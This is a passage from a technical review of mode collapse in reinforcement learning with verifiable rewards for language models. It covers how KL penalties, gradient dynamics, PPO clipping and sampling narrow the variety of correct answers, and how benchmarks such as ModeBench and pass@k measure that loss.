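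Dymetman illustrates the ranking with five possible responses, of which the first three are valid. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so it is right half the time. A broad policy keeps the three valid responses in the reference model's proportions and wastes 7% on invalid ones. A narrow policy puts 88% on the third response and 5% on each of the other two valid ones, which leaves only 2% for invalid responses. The table adds the filtered model and a policy that always gives the first response:

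| Policy | Valid | KL from reference | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.04 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.693 | 0.931 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| Broad | 93% | 0.441 | 0.886 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Narrow | 98% | 1.223 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.968 |
| First response only | 100% | 2.303 | 0.770 | 0.908 | 0.977 |

The narrow policy's validity is 0.05 higher than the broad policy's, but its divergence is also 0.782 higher. It therefore scores higher on the training objective when β is below 0.05/0.782, or about 0.064. *DeepSeekMath* uses a coefficient of 0.04, which is already below that threshold. Yet the broad policy is much closer to the filtered model. Matching that model would mean moving 7% of the broad policy's probability, compared with 54% of the narrow policy's. When β is below about 0.019, always giving the first response scores higher than either policy.

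The filtered model has the highest score in every column. The narrow policies are the best option only if the model being trained cannot reproduce the filtered one, so the argument depends on how limited language models are. Dymetman argues that a narrow policy is easy to represent because the model only has to memorise one token after another along a single path. The filtered model has to get the proportions right at every point where correct solutions branch, and those proportions depend on how many of the possible continuations will turn out correct. Earlier work had proved that some simple checks produce filtered distributions that no standard language model can express. It is less clear whether this matters much for a large model solving mathematics problems, and Dymetman describes the conclusion as a qualitative prediction with no formal guarantee.

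Dymetman built a very small language model to show the mechanism in an actual optimisation. It generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first token directly. The reference model has no such restriction and generates a valid sequence about 35% of the time. Dymetman computed all the gradients exactly by listing the 27 possible sequences, so there was no sampling noise.

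At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, valid sequences that a model can write by repeating the previous token. The six other valid sequences, which make up about 49% of the filtered model, had almost disappeared. At β = 0.1, the trained model put 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman stresses that the same small family contains policies much closer to the filtered model. But the closest by forward KL, a measure that heavily penalises missing modes, is right only 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference model, so few developers would choose it.

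The limited family also explains only part of this collapse, the narrowing from nine sequences to three. To be always right, the small model has to tie each middle token to one outer token, so it can write at most three different valid sequences. But it can write 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions with almost no errors. Among policies that are always right, the penalty is smallest for the one closest to the reference model. That mixture is closer than 000 alone, so writing only 000 is never the best the small model can do. Gradient ascent must account for the further narrowing from three sequences to one.

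### Is reverse KL to blame?

Many papers blame collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), is an average over the policy's own responses, while the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), is an average over the target's. Suppose the target has two equally likely modes, and the policy reproduces one perfectly but never produces the other. The reverse KL is then only log 2, about 0.69, but the forward KL is infinite. For this reason, textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

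Kruszewski, Erbacher, Dymetman and colleagues (2025) apply this to training with verifiable rewards in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They accept that the target is diverse and attribute the problem to how training approaches it. The gradient of the reverse KL has a reward part with weight 1/β and a part with weight 1 that pulls the policy back towards the reference model. At β = 0.04, the reward part has 25 times the weight of the other part, and at β = 0.001 it has 1,000 times. As β falls, the target gets closer to the filtered model, but the training increasingly resembles plain reward maximisation. Developers also cannot use reverse KL to target the filtered model directly. A language model gives every text some probability and the filtered model gives wrong answers none, so the divergence is always infinite.

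Li, Li and colleagues (2026) state the diagnosis more strongly in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. They treat GRPO as the limit of training with an entropy bonus whose weight falls to zero, and say that the target in this limit is the single highest-reward response. This is true when only one response has the highest reward, as in a routing problem with one shortest tour. With a pass/fail reward, the target in the same limit is an even spread over all the correct responses, which is close to the opposite of collapse.

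Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call the penalty itself "a primary cause" of lost diversity. This penalty is also a reverse KL, but measured from the reference model. In their experiments, training with it led to one style of solution, while a forward-KL penalty preserved several. However, their forward-KL method also samples solutions from the reference model before training, has the policy keep rehearsing them, and applies the penalty only to questions that the reference model already answers well. The rehearsal may explain as much of the extra variety as the direction of the divergence does.

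GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook intuition does not transfer to penalties. Reversing the direction of the penalty does not make the policy minimise a forward KL to the old target. It produces a new target. Repeating the earlier derivation with a forward-KL penalty gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses have equal rewards, their odds are once again the reference model's odds, so for ties between correct answers the direction of the penalty makes no difference at the optimum. For unequal rewards it makes a large one. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.01, the forward-KL penalty gives odds of 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 for the reverse-KL penalty. This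 gentler treatment extends to wrong answers. If the reference model is right half the time and β is 0.04, the forward-KL optimum is still wrong about 2% of the time, while the reverse-KL optimum is wrong once in 72 billion responses.

The forward and reverse KL to a given target are both zero when the policy matches it and positive otherwise, so mode-seeking can only matter when the policy falls short of the target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two bell curves. If the reward for each output is proportional to the logarithm of how under-represented it is in the reference model, the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty is exactly the desired mixture, with both modes in the right proportions.

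Korbak and Perez had already distinguished choosing a target distribution from approximating it, which resolves much of the dispute. When good answers earn unequal rewards and β is small, the target itself is narrow, and GX-Chen and colleagues are right to attribute the collapse to the objective. When rewards are equal and the reference model is varied, the target is also varied, so any further narrowing comes from failing to reach it. Reverse KL is a plausible cause in that case, because it penalises missing modes so lightly. Without a KL penalty, as in the many reasoning recipes that RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes, there is no unique target.

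*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a third position, attributing the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward and treating the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. This fits the runs without a penalty, which also lose diversity. But under a pass/fail reward, every policy that is always right has the same average reward, so the pressure has to act through the training updates.

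Dymetman ran an experiment that supports that reading. He removed the restriction on the three-token model, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly, and trained it from the reference model with exact gradients. At small β it still collapsed, because the steep early gain in validity moved it towards a nearly deterministic policy before it got near the target. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, although the objective was the same.

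## How the updates concentrate probability

The collapse in Dymetman's last experiment must come from the path gradient ascent takes towards the optimum. We can calculate this path by hand when there are only a few possible responses.

### Two correct answers, one winner

Suppose a question has a handful of possible responses, and the policy keeps one adjustable number for each, its logit z_i. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling:

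$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Response i earns reward r_i. The average reward, V, is the sum of π_k r_k over all responses, and with a pass/fail reward it is the pass rate. Raising z_i makes response i more likely at the expense of the others, and changes the average reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - V)$$

The term in brackets is the advantage of response i. The factor π_i appears because a response the policy rarely produces adds little to the average, so changing its logit has little effect.

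Under gradient flow, which is gradient ascent in infinitely small steps, each logit moves at the rate given by its own derivative. The logarithm of π₁/π₂ is just z₁ − z₂, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \pi_1(r_1 - V) - \pi_2(r_2 - V)$$

If both responses are correct, both rewards are 1 and this becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

The right side is positive whenever response 1 is more common than response 2 and the policy still makes mistakes. The common correct answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the rare one, although both earn the same reward.

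Take two correct answers, A at 0.30 and B at 0.10, and a wrong answer at 0.60. The pass rate is 0.40, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 and B's at 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. The wrong answer's logit falls at 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. With a learning rate of 1, the first five steps look like this:

| Step | A | B | Wrong | Odds of A to B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
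| 1 | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 | 3.4 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.123 | 0.401 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.564 | 0.126 | 0.309 | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.638 | 0.125 | 0.237 | 5.1 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.695 | 0.120 | 0.185 | 5.8 | 0.82 |

B's probability rises for three steps because B gains some of the probability that the wrong answer loses. From step 4, B's probability falls, even though B is always correct.

The factor 1 − V then slows the updates. Solving the equations for this example shows that the odds pass 10 to 1 at about step 13, when the pass rate is 94%. They reach 100 to 1 only at about step 950, when the pass rate is 99.95%, and 1,000 to 1 at about step 94,000. Late in training, the odds grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. In the limit, A has all the probability, but without other effects, a run of ordinary length would stop well short of that.

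### Is expected return to blame?

The general equation above is the main theorem of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The paper attributes collapse to the probability that multiplies each reward in the average, and proposes dividing that probability out. It concludes that the odds diverge exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm".

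The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support conclusions this strong. Exponential growth would require constant drift, and the drift fades as the winner's advantage shrinks. An entropy bonus adds a term that pushes the probabilities of the two correct answers back towards each other. The choice of optimiser also matters a great deal. Natural policy gradient, an older method that measures its steps by how far the policy's probabilities move, multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its advantage and then rescales. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so with exact gradients the ratio of their probabilities never changes. The rich-get-richer effect therefore depends on using ordinary gradient ascent on logits as well as on maximising expected return.

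The paper's grid experiment shows how strong the effect can be. Two outcomes earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 to outcome B. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training but ended up at A nearly every time. If the policy had spread its probability evenly over all 42 paths, it would have reached A five times in six. The larger number of paths to A therefore explains its early advantage, but not why the policy almost stopped reaching B.

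### What the proofs assume

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, prove the winner-take-all limit for solution modes. If one correct mode starts strictly ahead of the other correct ones, the pass rate tends to 1 and that mode's share of the correct responses tends to 100%. They are open about what the model omits: KL and entropy terms, finite steps, clipping, the optimiser's memory of past gradients, and parameters that several modes share. They also assume that the policy generates fresh responses for every update.

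The theory depends mainly on the assumption that each mode has its own logit. A solution method that a model uses 30% of the time covers an enormous number of texts, each with a minute probability. If every text had its own logit, each update would be proportional to that text's minute probability, and the policy would hardly move. Lochab and colleagues avoid this by letting each "response" in their theory stand for a cluster of texts with the same strategy. This is reasonable, since reinforcing one wording of a method presumably makes the others more likely too, but it means that the theory relies on shared parameters among texts within a cluster while ignoring them between clusters.

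The equation fits a single branching token more naturally, because the model computes one logit per option when the next word determines whether it splits 48 or takes a quarter of 4800. The reward r_i is the success rate of whatever follows that word. In the multiplication example, both routes succeed 90% of the time and the overall pass rate is 50%, so the log odds between them change at a rate of (0.30 − 0.15) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.06 per unit of training time.

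### Answers that training never draws

Real training estimates the gradient from a few responses per prompt instead of computing it exactly. At the start of training in the example above, a group of eight responses has a 43% chance of containing no B. An answer with probability 0.01 is absent from 85% of groups of 16.

An answer that is absent from one group does not always lose probability. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the absent answer keeps its logit, and its probability changes only because the other answers' logits change. For example, if the first group contains three A's, five wrong answers and no B, a learning rate of 1 raises B's probability from 0.100 to 0.105, because the wrong answer whose logit fell was more common than A. At step 5, a group with six A's and two wrong answers lowers B's probability from 0.120 to 0.092.

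Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, prove a general version of this. All unsampled answers lose probability if every correct answer in the group was more probable before the update than every wrong one. A model that already does well on a question is therefore most likely to lose its other ways of solving it. They attribute this loss to small groups, arguing that the KL-penalised optimum never makes a correct answer less likely. But sampling can't be the whole cause, because B declines in the table above even without sampling.

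Random sampling can also make a policy favour one of several equally likely correct answers. With exact gradients, two correct answers that start out equally likely stay that way. Lochab and colleagues used GRPO to train a small softmax policy from equal probabilities, with three of the possible outputs correct. The policy settled on whichever correct output it happened to sample more often early on. They also identify a point of no return at a probability of about 1/K, where K is the number of responses in a group. An answer with a probability well below this almost never appears in a group, so it receives almost no direct reinforcement. d'Aliberti and colleagues bound the average size of the update to a rare mode's logit and find that it shrinks in proportion to the mode's probability.

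Drawing more responses per question helps only a little. d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the group size from 16 to 24 responses and, in separate runs, trained for 12 passes over the data instead of 8. Averaged over five kinds of task, two correct responses to the same question differed in mode 0.4% of the time in the original runs, 0.8% with the larger groups and 1.3% with the longer training. The larger groups increased the share of updates that used a group with both right and wrong responses only from 16% to 18.5%.

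Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, looked for the same losses in a language model. They drew 64 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a set of 500 competition problems. Then they followed the probability of individual correct solutions through 300 steps of GRPO:

| Correct solutions tracked | Change in probability |
|---|---|
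| The two most likely for each problem | about 1.6 times |
| The two least likely for each problem | about 0.3 times |
| Those for problems with at most two correct solutions | about 0.4 times |

Hong and colleagues call this fall to a third extinction, which overstates it. The result also fits poorly with their explanation that training misses rare solutions, because they chose the solutions to track from the same fixed pool they trained on, so the rare ones were available to the updates. In addition, the probability of one exact text can fall while other wordings of the same method become more likely. Still, common correct solutions became more likely and rare correct ones less likely, as the theory predicts.

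### How the loss spreads between prompts

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that narrows its answers to one question can also narrow its answers to another. Fan and colleagues showed this with a toy classifier whose inputs are cat breeds. For a Persian, both "Cat" and "Persian" counted as correct. After training only on Persians, the classifier always gave the same one of those two labels, and which one depended on chance early in training. Its accuracy on Siamese cats also got worse, and it fell faster when the classifier's features linked the two breeds more closely.

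Group size had opposite effects in the two parts of the experiment. Larger groups delayed the collapse on Persians, because early luck mattered less, but sped up the damage to Siamese. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, generally caused faster collapse than plain gradient steps. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its running average of past gradients, which prolongs the influence of early luck.

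A four-label classifier is very different from a reasoning model, but it has the shared parameters that the proofs leave out, and these did not prevent the collapse.

### What the clip does to rare tokens

PPO's clip limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so it allows rare tokens a smaller absolute increase than common ones. With ε at 0.2, the objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 in one round of updates. Even if the token reached that limit every round, it would need 19 rounds to get to 0.30. A token at 0.90 never reaches the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.90 is more than 1. The upper clip therefore slows the rise of unlikely tokens that turn out to be good, but doesn't restrict tokens that are already very likely.

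Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two clipping boundaries' effects on entropy, which is zero when the next token is certain and grows as the model spreads probability over more tokens. When one token dominates, small shifts in its probability produce large relative changes in all the others, so mostly rare tokens cross the boundaries. The upper clip lowers entropy by stopping these tokens' probabilities from rising further, while the lower clip raises it by stopping them from falling further.

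The proof covers a single step on one sample and assumes a separate logit for every token in every context. It also requires a dominant token, which for a vocabulary of 150,000 means a top probability of nearly 99%. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 63% of positions had a top token with a probability of 99% or more before training, and 86% did after 360 steps. So the condition holds at most positions, but perhaps not at those where the model chooses between methods, which matter most for diversity.

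Park and colleagues therefore tested the effect directly. They copied a model partway through training and gave each copy one update from the same batch and optimiser state, varying only the clipping. The upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015 in that update, and the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006. With both boundaries at their usual 0.2, the net effect of clipping is to lower entropy.

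Entropy fell even when models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families were trained on random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. It rose when the upper clip was removed and the lower one kept. This is convincing evidence that clipping alone can narrow a policy. With real rewards, entropy still fell without the upper clip, though less steeply, so the reward signal also narrows the policy. In runs that take one gradient step per batch, clipping has no effect, and only the reward signal does this.

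### The decline in entropy

Most developers first notice collapse as a falling entropy curve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, describes a typical case in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

The best-known study of this decline is by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven open models from four families without a KL penalty, using GRPO and two other algorithms. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between the two as

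$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where R is the score on validation questions, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants for each model. Constants estimated from the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 to within about one percentage point. For a given model, the constants were much the same whichever algorithm trained it. When entropy reaches zero, the formula gives a ceiling of b − a. If it held for the search agent above, that run would have used up about 65% of the improvement available to it at the start.

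Their explanation starts from how entropy responds to small changes in the logits:

$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{\pi}\left(\log \pi,\ \Delta z\right)$$

Entropy falls when updates reinforce tokens that were already likely. It rises when an unlikely token has a high advantage or a likely one has a low advantage. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and advantages stayed mostly positive throughout training, which is consistent with the steady decline in entropy. A capable model's most likely token is usually a good one, so most of the reinforcement goes to tokens that are already likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise attributes the decline mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

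The estimate does not account for clipping. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), it implies that random rewards should leave entropy unchanged, but in experiments entropy changes because of clipping.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives limited support for reading the fitted curve as the entropy a policy must lose to reach a given performance. It derives a curve of this shape by assuming that a policy begins with many equally likely strategies of differing quality and shifts exponentially towards the better ones. The gap to the best possible score then shrinks in proportion to exp(H/κ), where H is the entropy over strategies and κ depends on how sparse the strategies are near the best score. Cui's formula is the case κ = 1. But Cui and colleagues measured entropy over tokens, and the derivation needs some strategies to be better than others, so it doesn't cover strategies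 that are equally good.

There is also direct evidence against a fixed trade-off between entropy and performance. Park and colleagues trained a model with 15 combinations of clip boundaries, which produced a range of entropies. Entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relation to the average accuracy of a single response. In a 2025 summary for the training library verl, Cui and colleagues themselves report runs that scored higher than plain GRPO while keeping more than ten times its entropy. The performance ceiling seems to apply when nobody intervenes to maintain entropy.

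Token entropy is also different from diversity among correct answers. In the worked example, entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.98 over the first two steps because the most common response is wrong and losing probability, while the odds between A and B widen from 3.0 to 3.9. Entropy can also fall when a model discards its mistakes and keeps every good method. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that early gains in performance came with falling entropy on incorrect responses, so part of the steep initial drop in entropy is probably harmless.

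### Does PPO narrow more than GRPO?

In theory, PPO and GRPO should update the model in much the same direction. PPO's value model supplies a baseline that depends only on the text so far, and subtracting it reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average. For a single prompt with pass/fail rewards, GRPO's average update also points in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation changes only the length of this average update. When errors are rare, the division makes it longer by a factor of about √G, where G is the group size, or 4 for groups of 16 and 8 for groups of 64. GRPO should therefore keep narrowing the output distribution for longer on questions the model has nearly mastered, unless the PPO implementation also rescales its advantages.

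Experiments have not yet settled the question. Fan and colleagues tried several ways of computing advantages in their toy classifier, and all of them led to collapse. Raw rewards caused the fastest collapse, probably because a group of all-correct responses still produces an update, so random drift never stops. But dividing by the standard deviation led to slower collapse than subtracting the mean alone, the reverse of what the calculation above suggests. Neither these methods nor the three algorithms in Cui's study used a learned value model. There seems to be no direct comparison of PPO and GRPO that counts modes, so the safest assumption is that both narrow the policy, at speeds that depend on the settings.

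### Other failures called collapse

Researchers also use "collapse" for runs in which the reward falls sharply, a separate problem with different remedies. In mode collapse, the training reward usually holds steady or rises, and only the variety of good answers shrinks.

PPO's value model can cause training to break down on long chains of thought. Generalised advantage estimation multiplies the influence of a later prediction error by a factor λ, often 0.95, for each token in between. Over 1,000 tokens, the multiplier shrinks to about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the final reward has almost no direct effect on the updates for early tokens. Those updates depend instead on the value model's predictions, which may be badly biased at the start of training. VC-PPO (2025), a modified version of PPO, addresses this by training the value model beforehand and removing the decay from the value model's learning targets.

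Numerical error is another cause. Developers usually generate responses with one piece of software and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect by building a generator that matches the training software exactly. In one pair of runs with a 30-billion-parameter model, the mismatched run's training reward peaked at 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, while the matched run's rose to 0.753. In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the reward fell almost to zero. The matched and mismatched runs used the same algorithm and simple pass/fail tasks, so neither the objective nor the rich-get-richer effect can explain the difference.

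Entropy can also grow too large. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which the policy becomes so random that noise dominates the gradient and learning stalls. Accuracy stops improving in both entropy explosion and entropy collapse, so a developer needs to look at the entropy curve to tell them apart.

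## How much diversity is lost, and how it is measured

Token entropy is the easiest sign of lost diversity to measure, but it can be high even when a model varies only its wording and always uses the same method. Lochab and colleagues measured the fraction of mathematical expressions in each correct solution that did not appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. Averaged over four groups of competition problems, this fraction was 0.182 after ordinary GRPO and 0.154 after GRPO with an entropy bonus, so the bonus, if anything, made the solutions more alike.

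Counting distinct texts also takes little compute, but it treats "3 + 6 + 9" and "9 + 6 + 3" as different answers and includes wrong answers. The count is most informative when collapse is extreme. For example, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to write one-line Python functions. Before training, eight responses to a problem contained 7.99 different texts on average. After training, all eight were identical on every problem, and the repeated answer was often wrong.

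A second language model can judge whether two responses use the same method, even when they are worded differently. This works on free-form reasoning, but it requires an extra model call per response, and strict and lenient judges can give the same policy very different diversity scores.

### Counting modes with a program

On some tasks, the program that checks an answer can also identify its mode. d'Aliberti and colleagues summarise the results with pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

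$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

Here q_c is the share of correct responses that belong to mode c, and PCMD is the chance that two randomly drawn correct responses differ in mode. In the multiplication example, ignoring the muddles, the three sound routes make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the correct responses, so PCMD is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. PCMD is 0 when every correct response has the same mode, and 1 − 1/m when m modes are equally common. The reciprocal of 1 − PCMD is an effective number of modes, about 2.2 in the example.

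PCMD needs at least two correct responses to a problem, and it is insensitive to rare modes. If one mode has 99% of the correct responses and another has 1%, PCMD is 0.02, so losing the rare mode barely changes it. PCMD also depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between modes. In one Python comparison of two training methods, the better method yielded 0.43 more modes per problem in eight responses. The gap shrank to 0.08 when d'Aliberti and colleagues counted a divisor and its partner, such as 2 and 9 for 18, as the same mode.

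### Why pass@k can rise as solutions grow alike

For a single question that the model answers correctly with probability P, pass@k is 1 − (1 − P)^k. The shares q_c do not appear in this formula, so pass@k cannot detect a change in how the correct responses divide among modes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hard question has four good methods:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
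| Chance that a response is correct | 20% | 90% |
| Shares of the four methods among correct responses | 25% each | 90%, and 3.3% for each of the others |
| pass@8 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| Expected number of different methods in eight responses | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| PCMD | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Pass@8 rises even though the correct solutions become much more alike. The expected number of different methods also rises, because the trained model produces more correct responses, and any of them could use a rare method.

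Pass@k can fall only if the model becomes less likely to solve some questions. For example, a model might solve each of two questions 10% of the time before training, then solve one 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time afterwards. Its average accuracy would rise from 10% to 45%, but its average pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to 61%. Pass@k at large k therefore measures how many questions the model can solve at least occasionally. It is an indirect sign of diversity, useful mainly because ordinary mathematics benchmarks have one right answer per question and no way to identify the method used in a solution.

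### Trained models that fall behind their base models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) opened the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and visual problems. They sampled up to 1,024 responses per problem.

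The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 with repeated sampling. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

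They also followed one GRPO run on olympiad-level problems, with these results in per cent:

| | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 more points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, which the training objective cannot explain.

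The same study includes some of the few figures for PPO itself. PPO's pass@256 matched the base model's on the test problems (69.2%), was one point higher on the easier MATH500 benchmark (97.2%), and was slightly lower on the training problems (65.8%). This is weak evidence that PPO preserves coverage, because the GRPO figures in that comparison come from step 150, and if PPO trained for about as long, it was measured before most of the loss of coverage.

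Lower entropy explains only part of the gap in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although one might expect it to protect coverage.

The base model's correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the chains of thought that reached the right answer on the hardest remaining problems. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model produced a sound chain for five of six problems, and the trained model did so for four of six.

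Even this kind of check is difficult. One base-model chain that the paper prints as a correct example is for a problem about how many of 900 residents own all four listed items. The chain ends with the right formula, but it adds one set of numbers to 1924 instead of 2024 and another to 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right. The programming results show the same pattern and are harder to dismiss, since passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely.

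### What ModeBench measured

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench (October 2026), to count modes directly. It has five domains, each with 384 training and 128 test problems per difficulty level used in training:

| Domain | Task | What defines a mode | Average known modes, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Complete a colouring so that no neighbours match | The colouring | 6.3 |
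| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The expression, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The list of divisors returned | 229 |
| Algebra | Choose operations that isolate x | The sequence of equations | 5.0 |
| Pantry | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

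In one Python problem, a function must return one divisor each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, excluding 1 and the number itself. There are four choices for 18 and two for each of the others, so the problem has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. Functions with different code count as the same mode if they return the same four divisors.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each domain with GRPO and two variants, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which gives correct responses more weight when they are rare. PCMD on the test problems fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and domain. In Python, the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

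These comparisons require two correct responses per problem, so a model that has learnt to solve more problems is scored on a different set, which complicates the comparison. In a further check on graph colouring and Pantry, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 responses per problem and used only problems with enough correct responses both before and after training. They tested Dr. GRPO on three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and PCMD fell in all 30 runs. A change in the set of problems is therefore unlikely to explain the decline, at least in those two domains.

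The smallest model lost the most diversity. Across the five domains, the average number of modes beyond the first in eight responses fell by 98–99% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 42–72% for the two larger models.

These are strong results for short answers from small models, but the prompts asked for an answer without written reasoning. In Countdown and algebra, the modes are at least different routes to a result. In the other three domains, the modes are different valid results, and a model could vary its chain of thought while always reaching the same one.

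D'Aliberti and colleagues measured pass@32 on six ordinary mathematics benchmarks, which can't distinguish methods. After Dr. GRPO, pass@32 fell on four, most sharply on AMC 2023, from 87.5% to 76.7%, and rose slightly on two.

### Concentration in frontier models

Much stronger models also repeat their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, answered 128 of the harder graph problems eight times each. All 1,024 colourings were valid, but each graph received only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. Two answers to the same graph were identical 95% of the time, compared with about 19% if the answers had been spread evenly over the valid colourings.

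Drawing many more samples helped little. With 512 draws on each of 32 problems at that level, the average was 1.72 colourings. For Python, the average was 1.34 modes out of about 355 possible. Across the study's seven hosted models, the effective number of modes ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This is clear evidence of concentration, but it does not show that reinforcement learning caused it. d'Aliberti and colleagues had no access to these models before reinforcement learning, so they could not make the comparison they made for Qwen. Pre-training or imitation of example answers could produce the same pattern, and so could competent reasoning. A model that works through the vertices in order and always tries colour 1 first will reach the same valid colouring every time, even if it can still find others.

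Prompts and reasoning settings also affect diversity. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed solution hints from the algebra prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 0.9 more modes per eight correct responses. Turning off explicit reasoning raised PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Training on problems already solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k declines at large k but dispute what Yue and colleagues inferred from it. They attribute the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve, and argue that the decline hides real gains elsewhere.

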